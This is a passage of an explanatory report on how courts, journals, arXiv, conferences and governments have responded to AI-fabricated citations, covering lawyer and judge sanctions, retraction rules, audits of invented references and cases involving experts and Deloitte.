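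The penalty in *Fivehouse* was milder still. Rudy Renfer, an assistant United States attorney, was defending the government in a case about military health coverage. His brief contained made-up quotations from real cases and misstated what those cases decided. When the plaintiff pointed this out, Renfer called the error "clerical" and said he had filed an unfinished draft. He mentioned AI only under questioning at a hearing in March 2026, where he testified that he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, panicked and used AI to catch up. Judge Numbers did not believe him, because the deadline had been more than a week away.

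Numbers found that Renfer had acted knowingly, partly because he had chosen to file an AI draft when invented authority was a foreseeable result. That is a broad reading of "knowingly", since a person can foresee a risk without knowing that it has come true, but Renfer's evasions also supported the finding. Numbers said that such conduct would ordinarily justify a serious sanction, but he issued only a public reprimand because the press had already damaged Renfer's reputation and the Justice Department had reportedly fired him the day after the hearing. The department's own investigation was still open. In the same district, an assistant federal public defender who reported her invented cases on her own initiative was simply allowed to file a corrected document.

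A suspended Iowa lawyer cited an "imaginary case", *In re Mears*, to support his application to return to practice, according to the state's disciplinary board. The board moved to strike his filings, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier.

### The new filing rules

Florida has gone furthest in writing the duty into its court rules. Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing there, with or without a law licence, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) added these words to rule 2.515(d)(2), along with an explicit power to sanction the signer after notice and a chance to respond. Sanctions include reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissing the case, and ordering the signer to pay costs or legal fees. The rule took effect before the court's public comment period closed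 in August.

The new clause is stricter than an older one in the same rule, which says that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause has no such qualification, so a lawyer who honestly believed an invented case was real would still have made a false representation, although the judge could choose not to punish it. It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers misrepresented authority.

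Under a Texas proposal, signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how AI models behave when the right legal authority is missing. The State Bar of California has proposed that its rule on candour require lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. The rule is mostly about knowing falsehood, and the change could extend it to a lawyer who sincerely trusted an AI model and failed to check. Both measures were still proposals in autumn 2026, according to Demir.

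The Supreme Court of Florida also told lower courts to stop making their own AI rules. Several had required filers to disclose their use of AI and certify the accuracy of the result, requirements the Supreme Court thought reasonable but too varied. In Georgia, by contrast, Cherokee County's superior court introduced its own rule in October 2026, requiring a disclaimer on motions prepared with AI, according to WSB-TV's *Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers when tools used in court* (2026).

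### Are new rules needed?

Many lawyers think the existing duties are enough. A columnist in the NY Daily Record (2026) found it "a bit surreal" to see Florida's new wording in print, because lawyers should obviously rely on real authority. Georgia's Supreme Court practically concedes the point in its own rule, which says filings must be checked for truthfulness and accuracy "as the rules already require". The penalties imposed on lawyers since 2023 also show that judges have had enough power to act.

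*Fivehouse* is a better argument for a new rule than the number of cases. Judge Numbers thought Rule 11 was a poor fit for Renfer's brief because the quotations were false but the legal arguments they supported were valid. He used the court's inherent power instead, which raised the unsettled question of whether that power always requires bad faith. A clause like Florida's would have avoided both problems. It also gives people without a lawyer one plain sentence about what they are vouching for, though it helps them only if somebody shows it to them.

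The case for compulsory disclosure of AI use is weaker. A lawyer who has checked every citation gains nothing from disclosing, and a careless one can simply leave the disclosure out. Renfer did not mention AI even when a judge had ordered him to respond to the allegations. Disclosure might prompt a busy judge or opponent to look harder at a brief, but if most lawyers use AI, it will soon appear on nearly every filing.

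Langham (2026) notes in *a positive step* that Florida's change did not alter the state bar's rules of professional conduct. A judge can punish a false representation under the new clause, but the bar would still need to bring any charge under its existing rules.

### A prosecutor's invented cases in a murder case

Prosecutors and judges can do more damage with an invented case than a private lawyer can, because their filings and orders may keep someone in prison. Hannah Payne was sentenced in Georgia to life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, and asked for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, filed an opposing brief that cited nonexistent cases. American judges often let one side draft an order for them to sign, and Leslie also prepared most of the order denying Payne a new trial. The judge issued it in September 2025 with nine citations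 that were either invented or did not support the point they were cited for.

During the appeal in March 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court asked Leslie whether those citations had been in her version. She said she did not believe so and that the order had been revised. Nine days later, she admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI for her trial briefs and the proposed order without checking the citations. She identified twelve more faulty citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief.

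In May, the court in *Payne v. State* (Justice Land, 2026) suspended Leslie from appearing before it for six months and required her to complete 12 extra hours of training before applying to return. It also vacated the order refusing a new trial. The conviction stands for now, but the trial judge must decide the request for a new trial again, and neither side may draft the order.

A majority of the justices admonished Leslie's employer, the district attorney's office, because Leslie had filed the papers on its behalf. Two justices dissented on this point, arguing that the district attorney had to be able to trust her staff, had apologised and had already disciplined Leslie. The majority's view fits the duty of supervision better, because the district attorney did not promise to extend the office's policies to cover AI until the Supreme Court had found the fakes.

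The court was much gentler with the trial judge, who had signed an order containing the same invented cases. It "strongly" encouraged trial courts to review proposed orders carefully, and said its decision would not affect any proceedings by the State Bar or the commission that disciplines Georgia's judges. Leslie's suspension applies to only one court.

In January 2026, a California court ordered another prosecutor to show cause over an invented case and two misrepresented authorities (*Kjoller v. California*, listed by Charlotin).

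### When the judge's own order is false

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. According to the appeals court opinion, his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and relied on declarations from four people who "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Many of the supposed plaintiffs were real organisations, including the Mississippi Library Association (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*).

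The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order on the public docket with a corrected version backdated to the original date. He refused to restore the first version and called its errors "clerical". The corrected order still cited an appeals case that does not exist. Wingate (2025) explained the errors in October, after Senator Charles Grassley had asked about AI. In a letter sent through the office that administers the federal courts, he said that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity and that the draft had reached the docket without the usual review.

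In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, vacated Wingate's later, longer-lasting injunction and told the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The court called his orders "sloppy edicts", according to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*, but did not sanction him.

Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey also withdrew a decision in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out false quotations in it. He later said that an intern had used ChatGPT against his chambers' policy.

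The same problem has reached tribunals outside the ordinary courts. An arbitrator's award in Québec was set aside in April 2026, and an Indian insolvency tribunal's order has come before that country's Supreme Court.

An invented case in a court order is particularly dangerous because lawyers treat the order as a source of law. Legal databases now warn readers about suspect citations. But the notice that the UNC Law Library found on Westlaw in June 2026 described these as "not attributable to the Court", which is wrong when the judge's own chambers introduced them.

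### Do officials get off more lightly?

On the evidence so far, judges are treated more leniently than lawyers. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for not checking an AI brief and not being forthcoming about it. Eight months later, it only removed Judge Wingate from his case after he had hidden a false order from public view. Wingate took three months to give the kind of explanation that the Ninth Circuit expects from lawyers immediately, and did so only after a senator had asked.

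There are reasons to treat judges differently from lawyers. An appeal can correct a judge's decision, and judges who feared a fine for each mistake might decide cases less independently. Other judges handle complaints about a federal judge's conduct through a separate process, which is meant for misconduct rather than ordinary legal error, and only Congress can remove a federal judge from office. None of this prevents a judge from disclosing a mistake promptly.

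California has tried to prevent such errors by requiring its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output, as Demir notes. But the requirement (rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court) covers judges only in work other than deciding cases. An advisory standard covers their decisions.

The treatment of government lawyers is less clearly lenient. Renfer lost a job he had held for 17 years, a far greater loss than the usual fine. Leslie's six months resembles the suspension the Ninth Circuit gave the two immigration lawyers in *LNU*, though they also had to pay fines.

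The people who depended on the faulty orders did not contribute to the mistakes. Payne must wait for a new ruling on whether she gets another trial. In Mississippi, the teachers and students who had won the injunction lost it. Arrington reports that the state can enforce the law again while a new judge considers their case.

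## What do journals and conferences do about papers with invented references?

Journals have not corrected or retracted most published papers with invented references. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. By then, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in which the team found fake references, according to 李 and 梅 (2026) in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"). Many of those journals probably did not know about the fake references. Even when a journal retracts a paper, any further penalty usually has to come from the author's employer.

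### How a retraction works

Readers are often the first to complain, sometimes because their own name is on an invented paper. Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac got a Google Scholar alert that a dental journal had cited him, but did not recognise the title of the cited paper. A hospital librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in one Springer Nature article did not exist, and told Retraction Watch, a news site that follows retractions, that this was "a preposterous number". Other readers post their doubts on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

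The editor or publisher then asks the authors to explain, and requests the raw data if the data are in doubt. In January 2026 *Frontiers in Aging Neuroscience* retracted an Alzheimer's paper with duplicated images because its authors had not answered repeated requests for the data, according to the journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026). If the references are in doubt, the authors have to show that the cited works exist, which should take an afternoon at most. The journal may also inform the authors' employer.

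If the problem is small, the journal publishes a correction. In *Erratum*, Kim and Kipnis (2025) replaced one inappropriate citation in their review of the brain's lymphatic system with the right one, and the review stands. If the evidence is inconclusive, the journal can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers while the inquiry continues. A retracted paper normally stays online, labelled as retracted, with a notice giving the reasons.

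Most large publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body that cannot punish anyone. Many journals have copied its 2019 retraction criteria into their own rules; the *Retraction Guidelines* of Undana, an Indonesian university, are one example. Under these criteria, editors should consider retracting a paper if they have "clear evidence that the findings are unreliable" because of a major error or fabrication. Plagiarism and manipulated peer review are separate grounds. The criteria use invented data as the example of fabrication, so editors have to decide whether invented references also make findings unreliable. COPE also told editors that retraction is mainly meant to correct the literature, not to punish authors.

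### What the rules on AI require

COPE and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals adopt, both said in 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Both require authors to disclose how they used AI tools and hold them responsible for everything in the paper, including the parts a tool produced. The ICMJE also tells authors to review AI output carefully because it can sound authoritative but be wrong. Large publishers have similar policies but differ on what authors must disclose. Springer Nature, for example, does not require them to declare AI copy-editing.

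Few authors disclose their use of AI, so editors cannot rely on disclosures to decide which reference lists to check. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, found a disclosure in only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 journals, although earlier studies had put actual use at between 28% and 76%. Glynn (2024) analysed 768 examples of apparently undeclared AI use in academic papers and found that journals had corrected only a very small minority after publication, often inadequately.

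### The PNAS commentary

On 6 July 2026 *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, retracted a commentary on immune structures in the ageing brain published in September 2025. Its two authors, from Ariel University and Tel Aviv University, had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a set of PubMed identifiers into formatted references and did not check the result before submitting. 李 and 梅 report that most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases.

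A PubMed identifier is a serial number for a paper in the US government's database of biomedical literature. It doesn't contain the author or title, so the only way to turn it into a reference is to look it up, as reference-management software does. The authors had chosen a task that looks clerical but that a model can't do without a lookup.

The authors said they had real papers in mind and still had the numbers, so they could presumably have supplied a correct list. *PNAS* retracted the commentary anyway. The authors had also used AI to make the only figure described in the notice, and *PNAS* forbids image generators unless the software is the subject of the research, so we can't tell whether the references alone would have led to a retraction.

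The type of article also matters, because a commentary has no data of its own and relies on other people's findings to support its argument. For nine months, readers of this one could not trace most of those findings.

### What happens to the authors

The Hong Kong case was quicker and had more serious consequences for the authors. On 15 December 2025, the Springer Nature journal *China Population and Development Studies* retracted a paper on forty years of falling fertility in Hong Kong, about two months after publishing it. AI had made up some of the references. The first author was a doctoral student at the University of Hong Kong, and the corresponding author, who deals with the journal for the others, was a professor there. The professor asked for the retraction himself and gave up his posts as associate dean and in research administration. The university said it would deal with the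 student under its disciplinary procedures.

All of those consequences came from the university. A journal has little power over an author whose employer is unable or unwilling to act, as two retractions by the *Journal of Medical Ethics* illustrate. In May 2026 the journal retracted an article about bias in the pharmaceutical industry's use of AI. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), cites both evidence of manipulated peer review and nonexistent references, which it attributes to "undeclared AI use with inadequate oversight by the author". According to Retraction Watch, the author was an American high school student, who agreed to the retraction. The publisher, BMJ Group, would not explain what had gone wrong with the peer review. The journal promised to inform the author's organisation, a school district.

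In July the journal retracted an article about the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows doping. A critique in another journal, *Bioethics*, had pointed out that several of the article's references did not exist. The author said they had written the text and used AI only to understand the sources. The July notice, also titled *Retraction* (2026), describes the undeclared AI use as "a form of misrepresentation". The journal again said it would tell the author's organisation. The author had claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, but apparently nobody could find evidence of this on the agency's website, according to Leiter Reports' *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references* (2026).

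Brian Leiter, the philosopher who runs that blog, proposed that journals jointly refuse work for five years from anyone who submits fraudulent AI citations. A shared ban would at least not depend on an employer to enforce it. But an author whom no journal has identified could easily evade it. It would also be very hard on a doctoral student with one bad reference, who needs publications to get a job. Journals would need a fair way to hear appeals, which a loose group of editors does not have.

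Retraction alone does not help the scholars whose names appear on invented papers. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to six of them in March 2026 to apologise and tell them about the retraction. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, suspected that most such citations are never discovered.

### When the editors are the authors

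In May 2026 the two editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* and their deputy published an editorial about attacks on academic freedom. At least nine of its 31 references listed articles that don't exist or gave the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026). Some credited real scholars with articles they had not written.

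The editors could hardly judge their own article impartially, so the publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), the publisher asked the editors for details that would verify the references, did not get satisfactory answers, and retracted the editorial on 12 November. It only had to decide whether readers could rely on the article, and did not need to prove that the editors had used AI or had known the references were false.

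Springer Nature has been much slower with a paper in *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, which it publishes for Tehran University of Medical Sciences. The November 2025 paper criticises PubPeer for exposing researchers to "hyper-skepticism". Five of its 17 references do not seem to exist and three more have wrong links or identifiers, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). One of the invented articles is credited to Ivan Oransky, Retraction Watch's cofounder.

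The paper's last author, Mohammad Abdollahi, is the journal's editor-in-chief. He said the problem arose when two of his coauthors used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes. He also said the journal had run the paper through two programs that look for plagiarism and AI-generated text, and that neither had found anything. Such programs examine the prose, so a clean result doesn't show that the references exist.

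Within a week of publication, the journal added a note that the editor-in-chief knew of concerns and that action would follow. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not updated the article in November 2026. Springer Nature had called the case complex because an outside party owns the journal. Ownership may explain some of the delay, but establishing that five articles do not exist takes minutes. The Hong Kong paper also appeared in a Springer Nature journal and was retracted in two months. The obvious difference is that its corresponding author asked for the retraction, while the editor of *DARU* was one of the people under investigation.

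### How many papers have invented references?

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, where mainly physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review; bioRxiv, its equivalent for biology; SSRN, which holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities; and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

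They looked only for titles that do not exist. They first searched for each title in two large databases of academic literature and matched 95.1% of the references. A small OpenAI model then removed entries that were not academic works and helped repair titles that the software had misread. A second search left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar and accepted a title if they found a clear match or if several papers had cited it.

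Many of the references left over were innocent, because some real works are missing from the databases and some entries are badly formatted. So Zhao and colleagues did not label any particular reference as fake. They measured the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT, when it was fairly stable, and counted only the later increase. Suppose that 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025. The estimated rate of invented references would then be 0.4%. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

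| Collection | Share of references invented | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

The rise after 2022 is unlikely to come from something other than AI making references harder to match, because it appeared in all four collections, which store and format references differently. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the method accepts a real title with the wrong authors and can accept an invented title once several papers have copied it.

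Topaz and colleagues published their audit, *Fabricated citations* (2026), as a letter in *The Lancet*. They found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that number for PubMed Central in a single month.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each team could count. Topaz's team checked only the 77% of references that had a PubMed identifier (MedPage Today, 2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's number. The team also confirmed each fake against four databases, while Zhao and colleagues estimated a total. The audit is therefore better evidence that particular papers contain fakes, though Zhao's larger study gives a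 better idea of how many there are.

Both teams found that the steepest rise in fake references began in mid-2024. In the audit, one in 2,828 papers had a fake reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. This rise doesn't show whether newer models invent fewer references, because authors may also be using models more.

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by 0.1 points. Peer review does not reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

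### Does an invented reference make a paper unsound?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, think journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, they argued that authors take responsibility for the whole paper and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* quotes their argument. A guest post listed by Retraction Watch (2026) similarly called for an end to the test of whether an error affects a paper's conclusions.

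Their position is better supported by what an invented reference shows about how the authors worked than by deterrence, which COPE does not regard as the main purpose of retraction. The authors cannot have read a source that does not exist, so they may not have checked their statistics either. Readers cannot repeat most of an author's work, so they depend on signs like this.

But a clinical trial with sixty references may have one fake in its introduction, supporting a remark that everyone in the field accepts. The patients, measurements and analysis are real. Retracting the trial would lead doctors to ignore good data, and would put its authors in the same category as people who invent patients. Topaz and colleagues recommended prompt corrections or retractions where the fake references affect a paper's conclusions, a narrower rule than Bauchner and Rivara's. The number of retractions would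 also be a practical problem. The Retraction Watch database has a little over 63,000 entries in total, and Naddaf and Quill report an estimate that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 alone might include invalid references generated by AI.

Some faulty references are just mistakes. The *Lancet* audit gives the example of "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which someone probably shortened carelessly from a real, much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities (*Fabricated citations*). Mistakes are harder to tell from fabrications when most of the details are wrong. Sweden's national board for research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references. She denied that they were fabricated and blamed "ordinary editing mistakes", Retraction Watch reports.

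The narrower rule seems right for papers with their own data. An editor can delete the invented reference and check whether a real source supports the sentence that cited it. A correction is enough if the sentence is background, but if it justifies the dose, the choice of control group or the main conclusion, and no real source supports it, the paper has lost part of its argument. This test will lead to retraction much more often for commentaries, literature reviews and most work in ethics, because the cited literature is most of their evidence. The audit found fake references more often in reviews than in research papers.

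The number of fake references should matter too. Careful authors could miss one fake in sixty, but not twelve in fourteen. A correction should also make clear that the original source did not exist and how it got into the paper. Authors who quietly swap in a real paper are fitting a source to a sentence they had already written, and the Ninth Circuit refused to accept this from lawyers.

### arXiv and the machine-learning conferences

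arXiv does not review papers, but moderators reject some submissions with the help of automated screening. Zhao and colleagues, one of whom is arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were not checking reference lists systematically, so invented references probably tend to accompany other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the invented references still got through.

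arXiv has since set a penalty. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in 2026 that authors would be banned for a year if a submission contained incontrovertible evidence that they had not checked what an AI model wrote, such as hallucinated references. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before arXiv will. His reasoning was close to the argument from carelessness: if the authors did not check the output, readers cannot trust anything in the paper.

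A one-year ban from arXiv is a heavier penalty than a journal can impose, because in fields such as machine learning most researchers read new work there first. The penalty will fall mostly on newcomers. Senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. A beginner may lose more from a ban than an established professor, and is also less likely to spot a reference that looks wrong.

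Papers at machine-learning conferences, which matter as much as journals in that field, have the same problem. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported more than 50 hallucinations in papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and 100 in papers accepted by NeurIPS for 2025. Another team counted about 300 papers with hallucinated references at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding fakes, but anyone can check whether a listed reference exists.

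ICLR's 2026 rules made authors responsible for anything a language model contributed and allowed the organisers to reject a paper without review for breaking them. NeurIPS responded to GPTZero's findings by saying that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. A conference can consistently be strict before acceptance and still judge each published paper on its merits, because turning away a submission is much less disruptive than withdrawing a paper that others have begun to build on.

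Checking references before publication would avoid much of the argument about retraction. The *Science* journals told the news site STAT that they already do this automatically and had found no fakes in their published papers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they also had tools for it, while PLOS was still exploring the options. Topaz began his audit after a journal's staff told him that a citation in his own manuscript did not lead to any source. He regularly uses AI to polish his writing, and said the discovery had "deeply embarrassed" him.

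These checks depend on databases that are becoming less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for publications that don't exist. A checker that accepts any title listed in Google Scholar will pass an invented reference if an earlier paper has cited it. It will also pass a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, which Zhao and colleagues think is the more common problem.

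## What happens to expert witnesses, consultants and journalists who deliver invented material?

Expert witnesses, consultants and journalists who deliver AI fabrications usually lose credibility, part of a fee or a job. Judges disregard expert witnesses who cite invented sources, and the side that hired the expert can lose the case as a result. The Australian government recovered about a fifth of what it had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte for a faulty report. News organisations have stopped working with the writers responsible. Licensing bodies are known to have imposed little formal discipline.

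### Experts whose reports cite invented sources

An expert witness gives a court an opinion on a technical question, often in a written declaration signed under penalty of perjury. American federal courts admit the opinion only if it is reliable. The opposing side has good reason to check the sources and can usually question the expert under oath in a deposition before trial. Few journal articles or consultants' reports are checked by someone with as strong a motive to find errors.

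In *Kohls v. Ellison*, two plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against deepfakes meant to injure a candidate or influence an election. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor of communication. After the plaintiffs alleged that the declaration contained fabricated material, Hancock admitted that it cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. He had drafted it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and not checked the references.

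Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded the declaration in January 2025 and did not let the attorney general file a corrected one. She accepted in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion* that the mistake was innocent, and she praised Hancock for admitting it promptly. But he had sworn to the document and skipped the software check he normally ran on references in his academic papers, and she wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

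Provinzino excluded Hancock's declaration even though he had acted in good faith, which can spare a lawyer a sanction. The difference makes sense because a judge who excludes evidence is deciding whether to rely on it, and an honest expert can still be unreliable. She also suggested that Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked the results.

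The attorney general still had a second expert, but the plaintiff in *LeDoux v. Outliers* lost her case. She was a nurse who said the Army had court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. Her lawyer admitted helping to prepare the expert reports, and said the false citations came from two AI tools that the lawyer did not understand. The federal court in Tacoma had already excluded other experts on procedural grounds. In August 2026 it excluded another for his invented citations, found that the nurse had too little evidence left, and dismissed her claims for good, according to NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* (2026). Mealey's' *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that the lawyer's sanction was $3,000.

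An expert who cites invented sources may still be allowed to testify. In a mass lawsuit over the blood-pressure drug valsartan, a court-appointed special master allowed the testimony of an expert, Dr Sawyer, despite the nonexistent sources he had cited. In the ruling, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025), the special master found that Sawyer had otherwise used reliable scientific methods, though the fakes might justify an award of costs and tough questions at trial. The plaintiffs, who had hired him, counted ten faulty references and said that most concerned background facts. The district judge never reviewed the ruling, because she decided the case for the defendant.

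The special master's test resembles the sensible rule that a fake citation in the background section of a research paper does not discredit sound data. But the defendants said Sawyer had repeatedly testified that the articles existed and that he had read them. If so, his false testimony was a better reason to exclude him than the citations were. Hancock fared worse than Sawyer, even though he told the truth as soon as the attorney general's office asked him.

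### The citation that Claude garbled

In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic had to explain an error that its model, Claude, had introduced into a court document. Music publishers were suing the company for using copyrighted lyrics to train Claude, and the two sides disagreed about how large a random sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers Anthropic should hand over. Anthropic's expert, its data scientist Olivia Chen, cited an article in *The American Statistician* in her declaration. At a hearing on 13 May, the publishers' lawyer said that the article did not exist and that its supposed authors had never worked together.

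The article did exist. A lawyer at Anthropic's law firm, Latham & Watkins, had found it through Google. Another, Ivana Dukanovic, had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. In her *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), she said that Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. Her colleagues had opened the link, read the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but missed both errors.

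In *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the faulty citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but considered it less grave than *Kohls* because a person had found a real source. She struck the paragraph that relied on the citation and noted that the error undermined the credibility of Chen's whole declaration, even though a lawyer, not Chen, had used Claude.

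We can estimate what was at stake from the figures in the order. The standard formula for the size of such a sample is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (e² × p)

where p is the share of records expected to be relevant (0.00006, or six in 100,000) and e is the acceptable error as a fraction of p. Anthropic's proposed error of 25% gives about 1 million records, and the publishers' 5% gives about 26 million. Van Keulen chose about 11.3% and ordered 5 million. That is five times what Anthropic had offered, but both experts had testified that anything from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid. The damage to Chen's credibility may therefore have changed little.

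### An expert's prompts as evidence

An expert's use of AI can be damaging even when nobody reports an invented source. In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people. People who sued over it argued that 3M had not serviced the factory's gas detectors properly. 3M paid an engineering consultant $90,000, at $475 an hour, to write a 30-page independent report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

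One of the plaintiffs' lawyers noticed a five-page document that looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused the expert's deposition for three hours while he collected 350 pages of his ChatGPT records. He had asked ChatGPT for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding", according to court records quoted in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026). He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

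3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the plaintiffs called him to the stand instead. The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million. 3M denies responsibility and plans to appeal. The expert's testimony probably did not help 3M, but we can't say it decided the case, because two similar verdicts had also found the company partly responsible.

The prompts were damaging because they suggested that the expert had started from the client's conclusion. Lawyers will probably ask for experts' prompts more often. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling in which a federal judge treated the prompts that an expert's team had used to select documents for her as part of the basis for her opinions. Nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

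### Deloitte's partial refund

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told news outlets that it was "full of fabricated references" (Fortune, 2025). The report also contained a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment.

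Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to the Department of Finance. At the end of the project, its staff had given AI tools a full source list and some draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. Staff had also asked the tools to shorten their summary of a Federal Court case, which may have introduced the invented quotation. They had reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

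The *PNAS* authors and Anthropic's lawyers had also asked a model to format references, but given it only identifiers or a link. Deloitte's staff supplied a complete source list, and the errors still occurred.

In October Deloitte uploaded a corrected report that removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). The firm refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract's original value (CFO Dive). The department said the substance of the review had not changed. That may justify refunding only part of the fee, since much of the work was an analysis of the system's code. But the department had paid for independent assurance, which is worth much less if readers cannot trust the document.

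### Did the rules for consultants change?

The Australian government tightened its rules within months. According to Oberon Review, a new AI plan for the public service requires firms bidding for work through the government's central panel of management advisers to declare any planned use of AI, and new model contract clauses make them fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. Optional clauses already required suppliers to get the buyer's approval to use AI.

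A declaration at the bidding stage might not have prevented Deloitte's errors. The employment department had approved an AI tool for analysing code, but the faulty citations came from a different use of AI just before delivery, which Deloitte might not have thought to declare in advance. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte* (2025) reported that the department later rebuked the firm for claiming to have disclosed the use of AI, and that Deloitte corrected the claim. The clause on responsibility is more useful because it makes it harder for a firm to blame the tool.

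The government can also stop buying from a firm. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers in December 2025. The department had previously suspended a firm called McNair from the advisers' panel for about a year over incidents that an investigation blamed on one employee. But Deloitte is a far bigger supplier. The Australian Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) lists at least four Deloitte contracts that were active in late 2025, together worth about A$26.8 million, and the refund was less than half a percent of that.

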